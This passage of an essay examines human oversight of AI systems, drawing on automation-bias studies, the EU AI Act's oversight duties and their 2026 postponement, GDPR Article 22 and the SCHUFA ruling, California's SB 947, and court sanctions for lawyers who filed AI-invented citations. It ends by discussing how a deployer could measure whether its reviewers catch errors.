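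Whom people hold responsible can also depend on how an employer describes the AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described the AI as an "employee", managers found 18% fewer errors and assigned nine percentage points less accountability to individuals and eight points more to the AI. The work they reviewed was identical in each case, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), which names Emma Wiles of Boston University as the study's leader.

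Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, told Fortune (2026) that people became lazier because they felt able to shift accountability. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the subject. Still, a company loses little by calling its AI agent a tool and leaving it off the organisation chart.

An overseer may also feel less responsible when she has no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six actions, but an AI system let participants select from all six, four, two or only one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

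In a study by Faas and colleagues, people who could select only one action felt less responsible for a simulated crash than those with more options. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Those with one option also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the action the AI system left them was always the right one. A company may therefore get better results by removing a person's choices, but it shouldn't then present that person's approval as independent oversight. The participants were volunteers, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not whether they deserved blame.

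### Defaults, administrator policies and instructions to verify

Before a company buys an AI system, the developer has already decided what the system does by default, which settings administrators can change and what users see when the system is unsure. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it changed the way many customers supervised their agents. A company that had never set its own policy would have got Anthropic's default.

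Administrators can limit the options staff have. In Claude Code, for example, they can stop staff from bypassing permission checks. But the people who set such limits have to understand the work. A rule that blocks every outgoing email would stop the contract agent from accepting bad terms, but it would also stop the agent from sending the notices the company bought it to send.

Some controls are far cheaper for the developer to provide than for each customer. In the earlier example, linking each notice period to the clause cut the cost of a check from £20 to £2. If 1,000 companies each check 50 contracts a year, the link saves them a combined £900,000 a year. No single customer would pay that much, and the developer may not add the link unless enough customers ask for it or choose a rival that has it.

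Developers also tell users to verify outputs. OpenAI, for instance, asks users in its terms of use to evaluate an output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. This is reasonable, since the developer can't know that a wrong notice period will cost this customer £5,000. But a sentence in the terms doesn't give the employee time to check, a link to the clause or the knowledge to interpret it. If her employer copies the sentence into its own policy without supplying these, both the developer and the employer have left the checking to her.

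A specific instruction is more likely to help an employee reviewing a contract than "you are responsible for verifying all outputs". For example, "The assistant sometimes misses later amendments, so check whether one changes the renewal clause" shows her where to look. The results from Kupfer and colleagues favour specific instructions, although the briefings that Ventura and colleagues tested had little effect on trust. The employer should also say what happens to the other contracts in her queue while she checks, and who can extend the deadline.

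## What does the law expect of the person overseeing an AI system?

Few laws would require the employee's company to give her time to check a contract. The main law on human oversight of AI is the European Union's AI Act, and its detailed oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, score people's credit or help decide who gets public benefits, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A tool that summarises supplier contracts almost certainly isn't high-risk, and neither are most chat assistants and coding agents. But if a company in the EU buys a system to rank job applicants, the rules will apply to how its recruiters oversee it.

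### What the developer and the deployer have to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must stop in a safe state, which is harder to arrange for processes that Bainbridge said cannot just stop.

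The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. The second check adds less if both people compare the same blurred photos, because they will probably make some of the same mistakes.

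The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of an AI system to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

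A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. An error that the overseer catches before it causes such harm doesn't count, so serious incident reports will show the authorities some failures of oversight but not how often oversight works.

The Act also doesn't say how many cases one person may oversee, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer that gives a reviewer 58 seconds per decision therefore breaks no explicit limit. A regulator could argue that such a reviewer lacks the "necessary support", but it would have to show that 58 seconds is too short for the task.

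### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 names automation bias and requires the developer to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on the developer doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a developer can warn recruiters about automation bias but doesn't set their deadlines, which can also lead them to rely too much on the system.

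Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce. Suppose a recruiter follows a wrong recommendation to reject an applicant. The developer can show that its manual contained a warning, and the employer can show that she read it. Neither fact shows whether she had the warning in mind when she rejected the applicant, or whether it would have changed her decision.

Experiments suggest that awareness helps only sometimes. In the study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who were warned about errors checked more, but Skitka's participants still followed most of their aid's wrong directives after a similar warning. A developer could therefore comply with this part of Article 14 without reducing the number of errors people accept.

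### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not change the content of Articles 14 and 26.

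A system that was on the market or in use before the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. A company that starts using a hiring system in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet them for that system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which concerns AI literacy and covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. Article 4 would apply to the employee's contract assistant if her company were in the EU. The original version required developers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The EU says the stricter duty didn't suit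 every organisation and burdened smaller firms.

The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. The European Commission had already said that the original article did not require employers to measure their staff's knowledge. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that companies don't need certificates or standardised courses under the new wording, but it recommends keeping records of training. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

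A general course on AI also won't satisfy Article 26. Cabral (2025) distinguishes the competence, training and authority that the overseer of a high-risk system needs from AI literacy, which is a reasonable understanding of the organisation's systems and of AI's benefits and dangers. A recruiter may know that AI makes mistakes but not know how to spot one in a ranking of applicants, or may lack the authority to reject the ranking.

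### When a person signs but a score decides

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses oversight through the rights of the person affected. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

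The word "solely" suggests that the rule is easy to avoid by having an employee sign whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her score, it explained its method in general terms but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

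The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal alone counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't have the details.

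The judgment therefore depends on how much the score determines the result, which a signature from the lender's staff doesn't settle, but it sets no threshold for "strongly". Staff who usually agree with the score may still be thinking about each case, so an investigator could look at cases in which the applicant supplied relevant information that the score left out, such as a new job, and see whether it ever changed the outcome. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 explicitly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

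### Firing by algorithm in California

California now has a similar rule for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output.

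The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used, so she can repeat its mistake. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that analyses timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who looks only at the timecards will see the same absences as the system did, whereas the employee's file may show that she is on protected leave. An analysis by the California Legislature describes an earlier draft that would have required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the final law doesn't require this.

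The law is also narrower than a version Newsom vetoed in 2025, whose restrictions he called "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill would have covered hiring and promotion as well as contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

In court, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The law doesn't define "primarily". The same clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions where one would expect "disciplinary or termination". That wording is probably left over from an earlier draft, but an employer could use it to dispute whether the clause covers firing.

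The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $120 of a manager's time, the penalty alone justifies the review only if the employer expects to be caught skipping it more than 24% of the time. A lawsuit could cost the employer far more, since a claimant can also seek punitive damages and legal fees.

### Lawyers have to read what they cite

US courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court referred a lawyer for possible discipline for citing a case that ChatGPT had invented. The court said that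 lawyers must at least confirm that the authorities they rely on exist by reading them.

A California appeals court took the same view in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), fining a lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented. The opposing lawyers apparently hadn't noticed either, and the court refused to award them legal fees partly because they hadn't alerted it.

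This duty is much clearer than a duty to be aware of automation bias. The lawyer knows what to check, looking up a case takes a few minutes, and she can refuse to sign. The judge can later repeat the check to see whether she did it properly. Invented cases still reach the courts, so a clear duty doesn't guarantee that people fulfil it.

A law California passed alongside SB 947 goes further, barring lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Another new law, AB 1979, stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

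### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume the person can do what the law requires. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys about 40 policies. He first argues that, on the evidence, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart.

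He also argues from this that a promise of human oversight can make it seem acceptable for a government agency to use an algorithm that makes too many mistakes. If the overseers can't catch the mistakes, the public has a false sense of security and the algorithm's faults remain. The agency and the company that sold the algorithm can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong, which makes her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. On this view, a useless oversight rule can be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

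An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the first argument. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, some said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override. The decisions were hypothetical, and the experiment didn't reproduce everything that Articles 14 and 26 require. Those duties don't yet apply, so nobody has been able to test them in force.

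### The best reply to Green

The strongest reply is that people can oversee some systems, and the law can require the conditions they need. The more skilled bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did better than their algorithm, and the physicians in Xu's study resisted wrong advice. If skill, time and relevant information make the difference, it makes sense to require them, as Article 26 does by requiring competence, authority and support.

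A person can also do things that have little to do with spotting a bad score. She can hear from an employee that the absences were protected leave, which the timecards would not show, and she can stop the whole system when complaints start to arrive. A rule that removed her because she misses most errors would remove these functions too.

Green's second argument is also weaker against the AI Act than against policies that rely on oversight alone. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and treats oversight as a protection against the risks that remain. Under the Act, a developer can't excuse an inaccurate system by pointing to the person watching it, though some organisations may still think they can. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop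 worrying about the AI once somebody is looking it over.

The reply is a good reason to keep human oversight, but not to assume that it works in a given office. Green doesn't propose simply removing people either. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and the evidence before the agency was allowed to adopt the algorithm.

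The main objection to this proposal is the delay. If caseworkers currently get 8% of benefit decisions wrong and a new system with untested oversight would get 4% wrong, waiting a year for evidence harms people too. An agency could reduce this harm and gather the evidence by starting with a small trial in which experienced staff recheck every decision before it takes effect.

### What a deployer would have to measure

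The AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a deployer would have to work out its own. Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that gets 400 of 10,000 decisions wrong, but the agency can accept no more than 100 errors. Its reviewers would have to correct at least 75% of the errors.

It also has to count the right decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. The table shows the result if reviewers correct 85% of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the 9,600 right decisions.

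| | No reviewers | Reviewers make no wrong changes | Reviewers wrongly change 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System errors that remain** | 400 | 60 | 60 |
| **Right decisions changed to wrong ones** | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| **Wrong decisions in total** | 400 | 60 | 252 |

The reviewers in the last column catch most of the system's errors but still fail to meet the agency's limit. An agency that measured only the errors they caught would think its oversight was good enough.

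To estimate the first figure, the agency could plant errors in its reviewers' work and intercept any they miss before a letter goes out. If reviewers caught 17 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 64% to 95%, so the agency couldn't be confident that it was above 75%. If they caught 85 of 100, the range would be about 77% to 91%. The agency should spread the planted errors thinly over ordinary working days so that they don't make reviewers more watchful. To estimate the second figure, it needs experts to recheck a random sample of the decisions reviewers changed.

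The agency would have to test the reviewers' authority as well. It could measure how long it takes to halt the system after a reviewer reports a fault, and check whether her manager lowers her quota while she investigates. It should also compare error rates for different groups of applicants, since a low average error rate can hide the kind of discrimination that the professionals in Italy and Germany failed to prevent. It should repeat the tests when the developer changes the system or the workload rises.

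Ordinary compliance records won't supply most of these figures. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises small deployers to keep evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and how they escalate problems. These records can show that a reviewer opened a case and approved it, but not whether she was right to. A successful appeal a year later may show that she was wrong, but a deployer that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum will no longer be able to check what the system recommended or what the reviewer did.
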